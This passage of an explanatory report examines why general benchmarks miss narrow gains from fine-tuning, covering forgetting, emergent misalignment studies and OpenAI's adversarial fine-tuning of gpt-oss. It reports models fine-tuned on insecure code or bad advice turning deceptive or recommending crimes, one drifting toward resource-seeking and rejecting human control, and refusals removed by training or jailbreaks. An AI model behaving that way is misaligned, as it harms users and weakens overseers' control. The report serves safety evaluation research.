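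Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI had similar expectations for gpt-oss. Because the model had already been through broad reinforcement learning, they expected more of this training to bring targeted improvements rather than dramatic changes in general ability.

### When general abilities do suffer

None of these methods guarantees that a model keeps its old abilities. Biderman and colleagues found that forgetting tended to worsen as training went on, and that code caused more of it than mathematics. A general test would have shown clear damage in some of their fully fine-tuned models. After repeated training on programming questions, full fine-tuning gave an average of 41.4% on the three forgetting tests, compared with 50.9% for a LoRA model of rank 64. *TSRL* (2026) describes forgetting as a continuing practical concern in systems that use reinforcement learning, too.

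Supervised fine-tuning does not always cause forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reviews newer methods that train a model on examples close to what it would have produced itself, and reports that they reduce forgetting. The name of a training method is therefore not enough to predict its side effects reliably. An accountant who fine-tunes a model on tax rulings in ordinary prose may see no change in its score on a broad test, while another who trains one for much longer on terse, unfamiliar forms may see a large drop.

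### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour far outside its subject. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Unlike forgetting, which only makes a model worse at a task, it makes the model more willing to deceive people or recommend harm.

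In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect when they trained models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, personal finance and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment, so the effect can occur even when a model learns from its own attempts. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not cause it.

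To find the cause, the researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after training. In the misaligned models, training had strengthened a pattern that they linked to toxic characters in text. Strengthening it artificially made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. On this account, bad advice about cars and bad advice about money both draw on a general tendency that the model learned in pretraining. Narrow training can then have broad effects because it changes something that many answers share, much as changing the weight a in the two-weight model affects all the general material. The researchers could also use the pattern to tell the misaligned models from the others, sometimes before the misalignment showed in their answers.

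Researchers still disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original study's headline rate of 20% came from eight questions that its researchers had picked for showing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion weights. To separate the effect from ordinary damage, they compared each model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code.

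The affected models also tended to become measurably misaligned late in training, after learning an average of 93% of the coding task. In five of the seven affected training runs, an earlier saved version had learned at least 90% of the task without this side effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the pace of training instead and found no model that fitted the narrow data equally well and was clearly better behaved. The two results are compatible because a model can perform a task nearly as well as it ever will before it fits its training examples as closely as it eventually will.

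The subject of the training data seems to matter as well as the size of the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice, and the share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, fine-tuning a similar Llama model on insecure code had a significant effect in only one of two runs.

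Superficial features of the data can also distort results. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, which suggested that the change was shallow. But in their own experiments, Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) found that most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared once they accounted for differences in answer length.

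In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to make such comparisons consistent by fine-tuning eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause misalignment. They measured eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, with about 400 test items for each, excluding items on the training subject. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same requests with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, which a single score would not show.

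In emergent misalignment, narrow training does have broad effects, but these would be an unreliable warning that a model has gained a hazardous capability. The datasets that cause emergent misalignment mostly contain bad advice, insecure code or other objectionable answers. A model that learns accurate chemistry from good textbooks may become much better at chemistry while behaving as politely as before.

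## Why general benchmarks miss a narrow gain

A model fine-tuned on chemistry could score 80% on a general benchmark both before and after training, even if its chemistry had improved a great deal. The benchmark may contain very little chemistry, or none of the kind the model learned. It may require only short answers, while the new skill lies in long practical work. The model may already have been close to the highest score the chemistry questions allow. If the model refuses some of the questions, its score does not show how much it knew to begin with.

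### Dilution in an average

MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, shows how averaging affects a narrow gain. The best models have little room to improve on this old test, but Epoch AI's *MMLU* notes that developers frequently use it as a headline indicator of general knowledge. It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, gives a total of 14,079 test questions. The released version has 14,042, of which 166 are about virology, according to the *MMLU* page in the manual for EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks.

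If training raises a model's virology score by 30 points and changes nothing else, the model gets about 50 more questions right. Its overall score rises by the subject's share of the test multiplied by the gain:

(166 / 14,042) × 30 ≈ 0.35 points

A difference this small could easily come from the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample of all those its makers could have asked. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays because of that sampling. If s is the share of right answers and n the number of questions, it is

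SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

For a model that answers 70% of MMLU questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 14,042), or 0.39 percentage points, which is larger than the effect of the virology gain on the overall score.

The same 30-point gain in professional law, which has 1,534 questions, would raise the overall score by 3.3 points, more than eight standard errors. Whether a gain shows up in the average therefore depends on how many questions the exam has on that subject, which is unrelated to how dangerous the subject is. Adding questions on other subjects makes the gain harder to detect. Doubling the exam's length this way halves the effect of the virology gain on the average but reduces the standard error by only about 30%.

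*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found that wrong answer keys were particularly common in MMLU's virology questions, so scores on them are not a reliable measure of a model's knowledge of viruses. Only the number of these questions is relevant here.

### Comparing two versions question by question

The standard error above describes one score on its own. When two versions of a model answer the same questions, an analyst can compare them on each question, which is more sensitive because it removes most of the variation in how hard the questions are. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted a test of this kind that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. It ignores every question that both versions got right or both got wrong. If training made no real difference, each remaining question is as likely to have changed from wrong to right as the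 reverse, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the result is from an even split:

z = (gained − lost) / √(gained + lost)

Kübler and colleagues looked for damage from methods that make models cheaper to run, and they could detect a drop in accuracy as small as 0.3%.

Suppose fine-tuning changed 55 of the model's virology answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, while 400 answers changed in each direction across the other 56 subjects.

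| Part of the test | Questions | Gained | Lost | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 55 | 5 | 6.5 |
| All other subjects | 13,876 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Whole test | 14,042 | 455 | 405 | 1.7 |

Analysts usually call a change significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. The change on the whole test falls short of that threshold, while the odds of getting the virology result by chance are far below one in a billion. An analyst who looked only for increases could use a threshold of 1.64. The change on the whole test would then be just significant, but it wouldn't show which subject had improved. A little forgetting would also hide the gain completely. If the model had gained 375 correct answers in the other subjects and lost 425, its overall score would be unchanged.

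Guessing alone can produce four hundred changes each way, even in a model that learned nothing outside virology. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many answers should change if a model guesses whenever it doesn't know. For a test with four options and 70% accuracy before and after, their formula gives (0.3 / 3) × 0.3, or 3% of the questions in each direction, which is about 420 questions in MMLU.

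Real comparisons can be even noisier. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between models and compressed copies that store the weights less precisely. In a typical MMLU comparison, 14% of the answers changed between right and wrong, more than twice the rate in the virology example. At that rate, a net gain of 50 answers would give a z of only 1.1. The two versions had identical scores in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

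Fine-tuning can produce large gains and losses that cancel out in an overall score. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models with the versions they were trained from and found, for example, that training models to follow instructions improved their mathematics but made them forget some culture and general knowledge. They argue that forgetting one fact doesn't "average out" by recalling another. Similarly, a model that gains a dangerous capability is no less dangerous because it has forgotten some art history.

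Testing each subject separately raises the risk of false alarms. With 57 subjects and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about three would look significant even if nothing had changed. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, an analyst can raise the threshold to about 3.3, and the virology result is still well above that. But the calculation requires the answers to individual questions, so an outsider who has only the two overall scores can't do it.

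A small test also becomes more sensitive if the model answers each question several times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates this for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, almost the same number as MMLU's virology section. Comparing two typical models by their overall scores reliably detects only differences of about 11 points or more. Comparing them question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

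### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

A small or noisy test of general ability is likely to miss a real difference. A ten-question exam, for example, would almost never detect a five-point improvement. If someone found a z of 1.7 and reported no significant difference, readers might conclude, without good evidence, that the model was unchanged.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a simple procedure. Before the test, the analyst states a margin, the largest difference that would still count as "the same". After the test, the analyst calculates a 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The versions count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. For a hazardous skill, an assessor mainly needs the top of the interval to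 be below the margin, because a loss of skill isn't a concern.

The margin determines how many questions the test needs. Singh gives a formula for an analyst who wants an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the versions really are equal:

n = 6.18 × d / m²

Here d is the share of questions on which the two versions differ and m is the margin. If d is 14%, which is typical for MMLU, and m is two points, the test needs 2,164 questions. With the same d, 166 questions can support only a margin of about seven points. If the true difference isn't zero, the test needs more questions than the formula gives.

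Even a properly run equivalence test can miss the virology gain if it uses the overall score. In the example, the 95% interval for the overall change runs from −0.05 to +0.77 points. With a margin of one point, the two versions pass as equivalent, which is correct for the average because it has hardly moved. But one point of MMLU is 140 questions, so a virology gain of up to 85 points could fit within that margin. The margin therefore has to apply to the hazardous subject itself. On the virology questions alone, the interval runs from about 22 to 38 points, which would exceed any reasonable margin.

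In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) show why a stated margin is useful. They trained protein language models on data without viral proteins and tested whether the models had become worse at other proteins. On 3,000 non-viral proteins, they showed that any change in prediction error was within 0.02 on their scale. That margin was small enough to be informative, because the gap on viral proteins was around 0.4 in one of their larger models. Researchers rarely state such a margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found none with a margin stated in advance or with released answers to individual questions on the tests it relied on.

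### Skills that the test leaves out

If a test has no questions on a skill, a gain in that skill has no effect on the average score. Better statistics can't help, because the test results contain no evidence of the gain.

Gaps of this kind are common in hazardous fields. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says that the pool of tests behind its general index contains "almost no cybersecurity benchmarks". Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index. General benchmarks can also miss knowledge of hazardous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left text on such subjects out of models' training data and saw no fall in general scores. If models score the same on general benchmarks with or without this knowledge, those benchmarks are unlikely to show that someone has put it back.

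A benchmark named for a whole field can also test only part of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding flaws in software from writing programs that exploit known ones. Most of the roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks it gathered measured exploitation. In June 2026, no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code still left the best models room to improve. Epoch AI instead used the number of flaws that companies reported, which rose sharply after Anthropic gave some of them access to Claude Mythos Preview. But those companies had also started spending much more on looking for flaws, so the rise could not show how much better the model was.

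### Formats that do not exercise the skill

MMLU has 100 questions on computer security, but answering a multiple-choice question is very different from working through a computer network for hours. In a long task, each step depends on the last, so a small improvement per step can make a big difference to the result. Suppose a tax return takes 20 steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes. It completes 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of returns correctly. If training raises its accuracy to 97% per step, it completes 54% correctly. A test of single steps would show a gain of only seven points, even though the share of correct returns more than quadrupled.

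The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were further behind closed ones in long simulated attacks than in short cyber tasks, although it tested them on only a few simulated networks. The institute could not tell whether models got stuck because they lacked the cyber skill for the next step or because they could not keep to a long plan. Training that fixed either problem could greatly improve a model's results in long attacks while barely changing its score on a short quiz.

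A model can also answer multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing the subject, by using shortcuts such as ruling out the other options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made versions of their biology test that were harder to answer this way, including one in which the model had to complete a sentence. If a model already gets some questions right by shortcuts, its score has less room to rise when it learns the subject.

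A model's score also depends on how its answers are marked. Singh changed only the rule a program used to pick out one model's final answers, and the model's score on a school mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. In Harmon and colleagues' study, models trained on code sometimes answered an ordinary question about American presidents with a reply followed by program code, which made the answer hard to extract. A fine-tuned model can lose marks on a general benchmark this way without forgetting anything, and those losses can offset a real gain elsewhere.

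The settings in which a model runs can also hide the effects of fine-tuning. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small open-weight model on medical advice, part of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers to unrelated questions looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning turned off, its behaviour grew steadily worse as the harmful share increased. Kaplan measured behaviour rather than ability, but anyone who tested the model only in its default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed the change.

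### Scores near the ceiling

A model that already scores 90% on a test can gain at most 10 points. The highest achievable score is often below 100%, because some questions are faulty or have wrong answer keys. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted curves to the best scores over time and estimated a limit of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam. These estimates are rough because each curve uses fewer than ten data points.

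Scores flatten well before they reach the limit. Epoch AI's indices use a standard formula for the relation between ability and score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α describes how steeply the score rises. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. If α(C − D) increases from 0 to 1, the score rises 23 points, to 73%. If the same improvement in capability raises α(C − D) from 3 to 4, the score rises only 3 points, from 95% to 98%.

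Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked similar partly because many of the cyber tests used to compare them were nearly saturated. Some comparisons also used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5. Newer, harder tests then showed a large gap between the two models in writing exploits.

A test that is too hard also hides gains. In the same collection, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0% on a test that counts only complete attacks. One may have been much closer to success than the other, but the test doesn't measure partial progress.

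### Refusals and the starting level

Refusals lower a score in proportion to how often the model refuses. If a model would get a share a of the questions right but refuses a share r of them at random, its expected score is a × (1 − r). Suppose training raises a from 40% to 60% while the model keeps refusing 90% of the questions. The measured score rises by only 2 points, from 4% to 6%, even though a rose by 20.

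In the extreme case, as with gpt-oss's score of 0 on a biology test, the starting score gives no information about ability at all.

General benchmarks also don't measure whether a model's refusals have changed. They consist almost entirely of questions that models don't refuse, so a model that stops refusing hazardous requests will usually score about the same as before.

### Composite indices

Combining many benchmarks into one index makes general comparisons more reliable, but it dilutes a narrow gain, just as averaging the questions within a single benchmark does. The Epoch AI index uses 41 benchmarks. In a simple average of 41 benchmarks, a 30-point gain on one would raise the average by 0.73 points.

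Epoch AI looks for the single capability value that best explains all of a model's scores, which gives a result similar to a simple average. Suppose 41 benchmarks were equally difficult and equally steep, and a model scored 50% on each. If fine-tuning then raised one score to 80%, the best single fit (the one with the smallest squared error) would predict 50.7% on every test and treat most of the gain as error. To show such differences, Epoch AI keeps its estimates of how hard each benchmark is but recalculates a model's capability from one field's tests alone. A model can then have, for example, a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155. But a field's score can still miss a gain in one skill within that field. Epoch AI's cyber tests mostly measure writing exploits, so a model that had improved only at finding flaws might hardly move on the cyber index.

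Some indices weight each skill by how often it comes up in real work. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indices of this kind for fields such as law and healthcare. This weighting makes sense for a company choosing a model, but it gives a rare skill little weight, however much harm that skill could do.

Kaplan found the same problem when measuring behaviour. In a preliminary test of seven kinds of misalignment, the overall score did not change after fine-tuning. The model's behaviour changed mainly in two of the seven: its interest in gaining resources for itself and its acceptance of human control. Choosing the two largest changes after seeing the results could have been misleading, so Kaplan wrote new questions for both before the main experiment. That experiment also showed a clear shift in self-interested behaviour.

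### When a general score is a fair warning sign

General scores give some information about hazards, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68. Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with much newer ones, which are better at nearly everything, and some pairs of tests had only a handful of models in common.

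Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the pattern. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything, or they may have many separate abilities that developers improve together because customers want all of them. Either would produce much the same scores. The post leans slightly towards the second explanation, because Anthropic's Claude models were better at using software tools, and worse at advanced mathematics, than their general level would suggest. Krakauer found that one general factor accounted for 92% of the variation in four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released since September 2024. That would fit growing specialisation, although the later group had just four models.

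Neither explanation rules out a narrow gain from fine-tuning. The correlations describe models that large companies trained to be good at many things, not models that someone has fine-tuned on one subject. Similarly, students who get good marks in one school subject tend to get good marks in others, but cramming for a chemistry exam does not improve a student's French.

A general score is more useful for judging what a model could do with a narrow skill once it had one. Long attacks on computer networks require planning, programming and recovery from mistakes, all of which general tests measure to some extent. The same extra training in computer security would therefore probably make a strong general model more dangerous than a weak one. This is only a tendency, since gpt-oss had the lowest general score of the seven models CAISI tested but the second-highest score on one of the cyber tests.

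General scores are most useful as a warning when a developer releases a new model after extensive broad training. If the model scores well above its predecessor, its hazardous abilities have probably risen too, as happened with Mythos Preview, and an assessor has good reason to run domain evaluations immediately. A clear rise in a derivative model's general score is an equally good reason to run them. An unchanged score doesn't justify skipping them, because one would expect the same result from a model successfully trained on a single subject.

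## A developer's own test: OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before releasing a model, a developer can find out what further training would add to it by running an adversarial fine-tuning test, in which testers fine-tune the model toward a hazard and measure the result. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and called the training "malicious fine-tuning". Wallace and colleagues, who ran the study, note that reports on other recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

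OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules on dangerous capabilities, defines a level called High for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the released model was below High in all three fields. The researchers tested whether someone could fine-tune it to reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and whether it would give the public more biological capability than existing open models did. They left out AI research because the model was far from High there and they did not expect a little more training to change that.

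### The assumed attacker

The researchers imagined an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist training data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

Expertise is probably the larger of the two obstacles. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to OpenAI's model card. At an assumed rent of two dollars an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. That figure excludes failed attempts, data and what the company had learned from earlier models.

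Few people fit the description, but one may be enough to make a strengthened model widely available. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort possible attackers into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like a developer's. They note that a professional team could remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Those users would not need the seven-figure budget required to strengthen a model themselves.

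OpenAI simulated an attacker by fine-tuning gpt-oss with the reinforcement learning system it uses for its own reasoning models. Most real attackers would have worse tools. The company described its method only in outline and kept the fine-tuned weights private to avoid helping anyone repeat the work, so outsiders cannot rerun the test. OpenAI also did not publish the cost of the training, and its model card leaves cost estimates for later.

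### Removing refusals first

The researchers trained one version of gpt-oss only to stop refusing, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, while it kept its score on GPQA, the difficult science exam.

The researchers then trained separate versions to do as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. Both could use a web browser, and the cybersecurity version could also run commands on a computer. The researchers also tested the version without refusals, so they could roughly separate the effect of removing refusals from the gains due to later training.

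### Comparison models and human experts

For biology, the researchers compared gpt-oss with three existing open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. When one of these refused, the researchers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) or resampled until the model answered. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on a DeepSeek model, to estimate what browsing would add to an open model.

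The closed comparison model was OpenAI's o3. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might already get from a closed model by using jailbreaks or splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that scored below o3 would probably be below High too. But METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's method, describes o3 as close to the High threshold in biology.

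OpenAI also tested human experts, most of whom had a doctorate in a relevant field and at least a year of laboratory experience. Nineteen scientists took ProtocolQA, a test of 108 questions about mistakes in published laboratory procedures. Twelve took TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built from 52 procedures that experts had used themselves and that nobody could find online. A model is therefore less likely to have already read the answers to the second test.

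Whether a model appears to outperform experts can depend on which expert baseline is used. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which people usually learn from colleagues or by doing the work, the experts' most common answers were right 80% of the time, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. Every model in the model card's comparison scored between those two baselines. On ProtocolQA, both OpenAI documents use a baseline of 54%, but the paper describes it as the 80th percentile and the model card as the experts' consensus. The median expert scored 42%.

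### Biology

The biology version improved substantially on many of the tests during training. This table shows where it ended up on OpenAI's four.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
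| ProtocolQA | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss. In the model card, which covers the release version, o3 came first on the tacit knowledge test as well.

The model did best at writing about biology and worst at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI had noticed this weakness early and added training material aimed at it, yet the model still did not reach the expert baseline on either test of laboratory procedures. The researchers also tried using more computation to answer each question, by having many copies of the model answer it and taking the most common answer, but accuracy stayed about the same.

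SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The tests whose size is reported had 70 to 200 questions, so a gap that small is weak evidence of a real difference. SecureBio also set longer tasks and had people probe the model by hand. The model card says that gpt-oss was below o3 in reliability and depth in that wider assessment.

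SecureBio had finished testing before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out. OpenAI tested those two models and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, so gpt-oss's small lead over open models had mostly gone within weeks. OpenAI concluded in the model card that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the work and judged that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in either field.

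### Half the biology data, the same biology scores

OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's biological knowledge during pretraining by filtering out some hazardous material and cutting several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To see whether the second measure had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. The two did about equally well on general tests of science and mathematics, so if the missing data mattered, o4-mini should have done better on the biology tests once neither model refused to answer. o4-mini did no better, and gpt-oss scored about as well as one would expect from its general ability.

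The researchers conclude that cutting the data was not an easy way to make the model safer, and that an attacker might not gain much quickly by putting general biology data back. The first conclusion is better supported. A model trained on half of a large literature may still have encountered most of its important facts several times, so halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing a subject. The two models also differed in more than their biology data. And the researchers say that further pretraining on the hazardous documents they had filtered out, which they did not test, might add to the gains from reinforcement learning.

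### Cybersecurity

The researchers trained the cyber version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, security puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. These challenges were at school or university level, or had no level given. The researchers kept the professional challenges for the final test. People often post solutions to such puzzles online, so the researchers blocked websites that carried solutions, and they saw no cases of cheating.

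OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeded, which is a lenient standard. Even so, fine-tuning raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, and the change was within the confidence intervals. In the model card, the fine-tuned version scored three points below o3.

OpenAI also used five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, where a model must plan an attack and carry out several steps in order. It expected a security professional to be able to complete all five. Without hints, every model scored 0%, including o3, so the test could not reveal partial progress. The paper implies that models had some success with hints, but the model card reports none for the release version.

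The researchers tried other ways to raise the score. They trained the model on successful solutions from a stronger one and had it choose among several possible next steps. No method added more than four percentage points.

They also estimated how far sheer repetition could go. Because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, they adjusted the formula for independent attempts to

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

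where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α measures how independent the attempts are. When α is 1, this is the ordinary formula. For an invented model with p = 5%, 64 attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success if α is 1, but only 34% if α is 0.5, because the 64 attempts are then worth only eight independent ones. From the model's actual results, the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could afford that when searching a copy of a program for flaws at home. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

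### Why biology scores rose and cyber scores did not

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser, but neither helped in cybersecurity. Removing refusals made no difference because the original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests. The browser was little use because the model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, even after training with the tool, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%.

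The model's failures in the cyber tests also had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too early, all failures of general agentic skill, the ability to carry out a long task with tools. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in this before the work began, and 264 more puzzles evidently did not improve it much.

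The rising biology scores are therefore weaker evidence of new knowledge than they appear. On the written-answer test, the model rose from 0 to above the expert baseline, but it had started at 0 because it refused to answer. Refusals were rare on the other three tests, so the gains must have come from the browser, from practice or from both. The researchers say that biological ability improved somewhat. But an attacker with much less money could have made the largest changes, since removing refusals is usually cheap and adding a browser requires no training.

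The experiment showed that practice on puzzles did little for a model whose main weakness was in another area. It used one model, a few hundred puzzles and no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, which is too little evidence to conclude that narrow training does not work in cybersecurity.

### Limits of the study

Wallace and colleagues say they may not have drawn out the model's full capabilities. Their training sets were fairly small and left out many skills. They gave the model simple tools, although earlier work had improved results with software that keeps track of a long task or divides it among several copies of a model. The tests were mostly harmless stand-ins for steps that could hold an attacker back. Tse and colleagues say that adversarial fine-tuning gives tighter upper bounds on what an attacker could extract than ordinary testing does. It does, but the result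 is still only the best that one team managed with one set of methods. In its model card, OpenAI describes its cyber scores as probable lower bounds.

The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models. Fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek R1-0528 or Kimi K2 would probably have scored higher, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look more exceptional than it was. This strengthens the case that releasing gpt-oss added little to what people could already do. However, because the rivals were not fine-tuned, the study does not show how dangerous they could become, or the total danger from open models in 2025.

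The researchers also warn against relying on the comparison alone, because a series of releases that each add little could together reach High. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from release was limited.

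### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to comment on the method before it finished the work. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and has published its own account, which OpenAI had to approve. METR says that it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

The review was narrow. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The first results METR saw came from a fine-tuned o4-mini, not from gpt-oss. OpenAI then took the comments it had received into account when it ran the gpt-oss experiments. METR made 17 recommendations and later recorded how many OpenAI had implemented.

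| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Getting more ability out of the model | 7 | 5 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigation | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

METR also writes that OpenAI's model card lists nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table shows eight. The card's summary combines all three reviewers' recommendations and lists 11 of 22 as adopted, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted most of METR's advice on getting more ability out of the model, but only a third of its advice on additional evaluations.

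The review improved the study. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so its result could determine whether a model counted as High. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test, which had overestimated the models' performance, and retested every model. It also added training material closer to that test, and results that separated refusals from lack of ability.

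METR's main remaining objection is that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for the "High" level, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI told METR that it decides by a holistic process and, later, that it has internal thresholds for biology which it set in advance, but it did not disclose the thresholds or how it chose them. The missing criteria matter here because the models scored above one expert baseline for tacit knowledge and below another. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they cannot check how far either model was from High.

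METR mentions one case that fell outside the review. A biology company with more money than the assumed attacker might heavily retrain the model for its own work and publish the new weights. The company would not intend harm, but others could build on those weights.

### How the scores have aged

The gpt-oss scores are out of date by late 2026. OpenAI had judged o3, the strongest model in most of these comparisons, to be below High in both fields. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in a new family, including the cheapest, as High in both. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

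Open-weight models have also advanced since OpenAI's 2025 study, in which no model could complete even an easy simulated network unaided. A year later, according to The Decoder, the UK's AISI found that the open-weight Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own when directed to and given initial access. The two tests used different simulated networks, so their results are not directly comparable. Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models, which produced full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks where it produced none.

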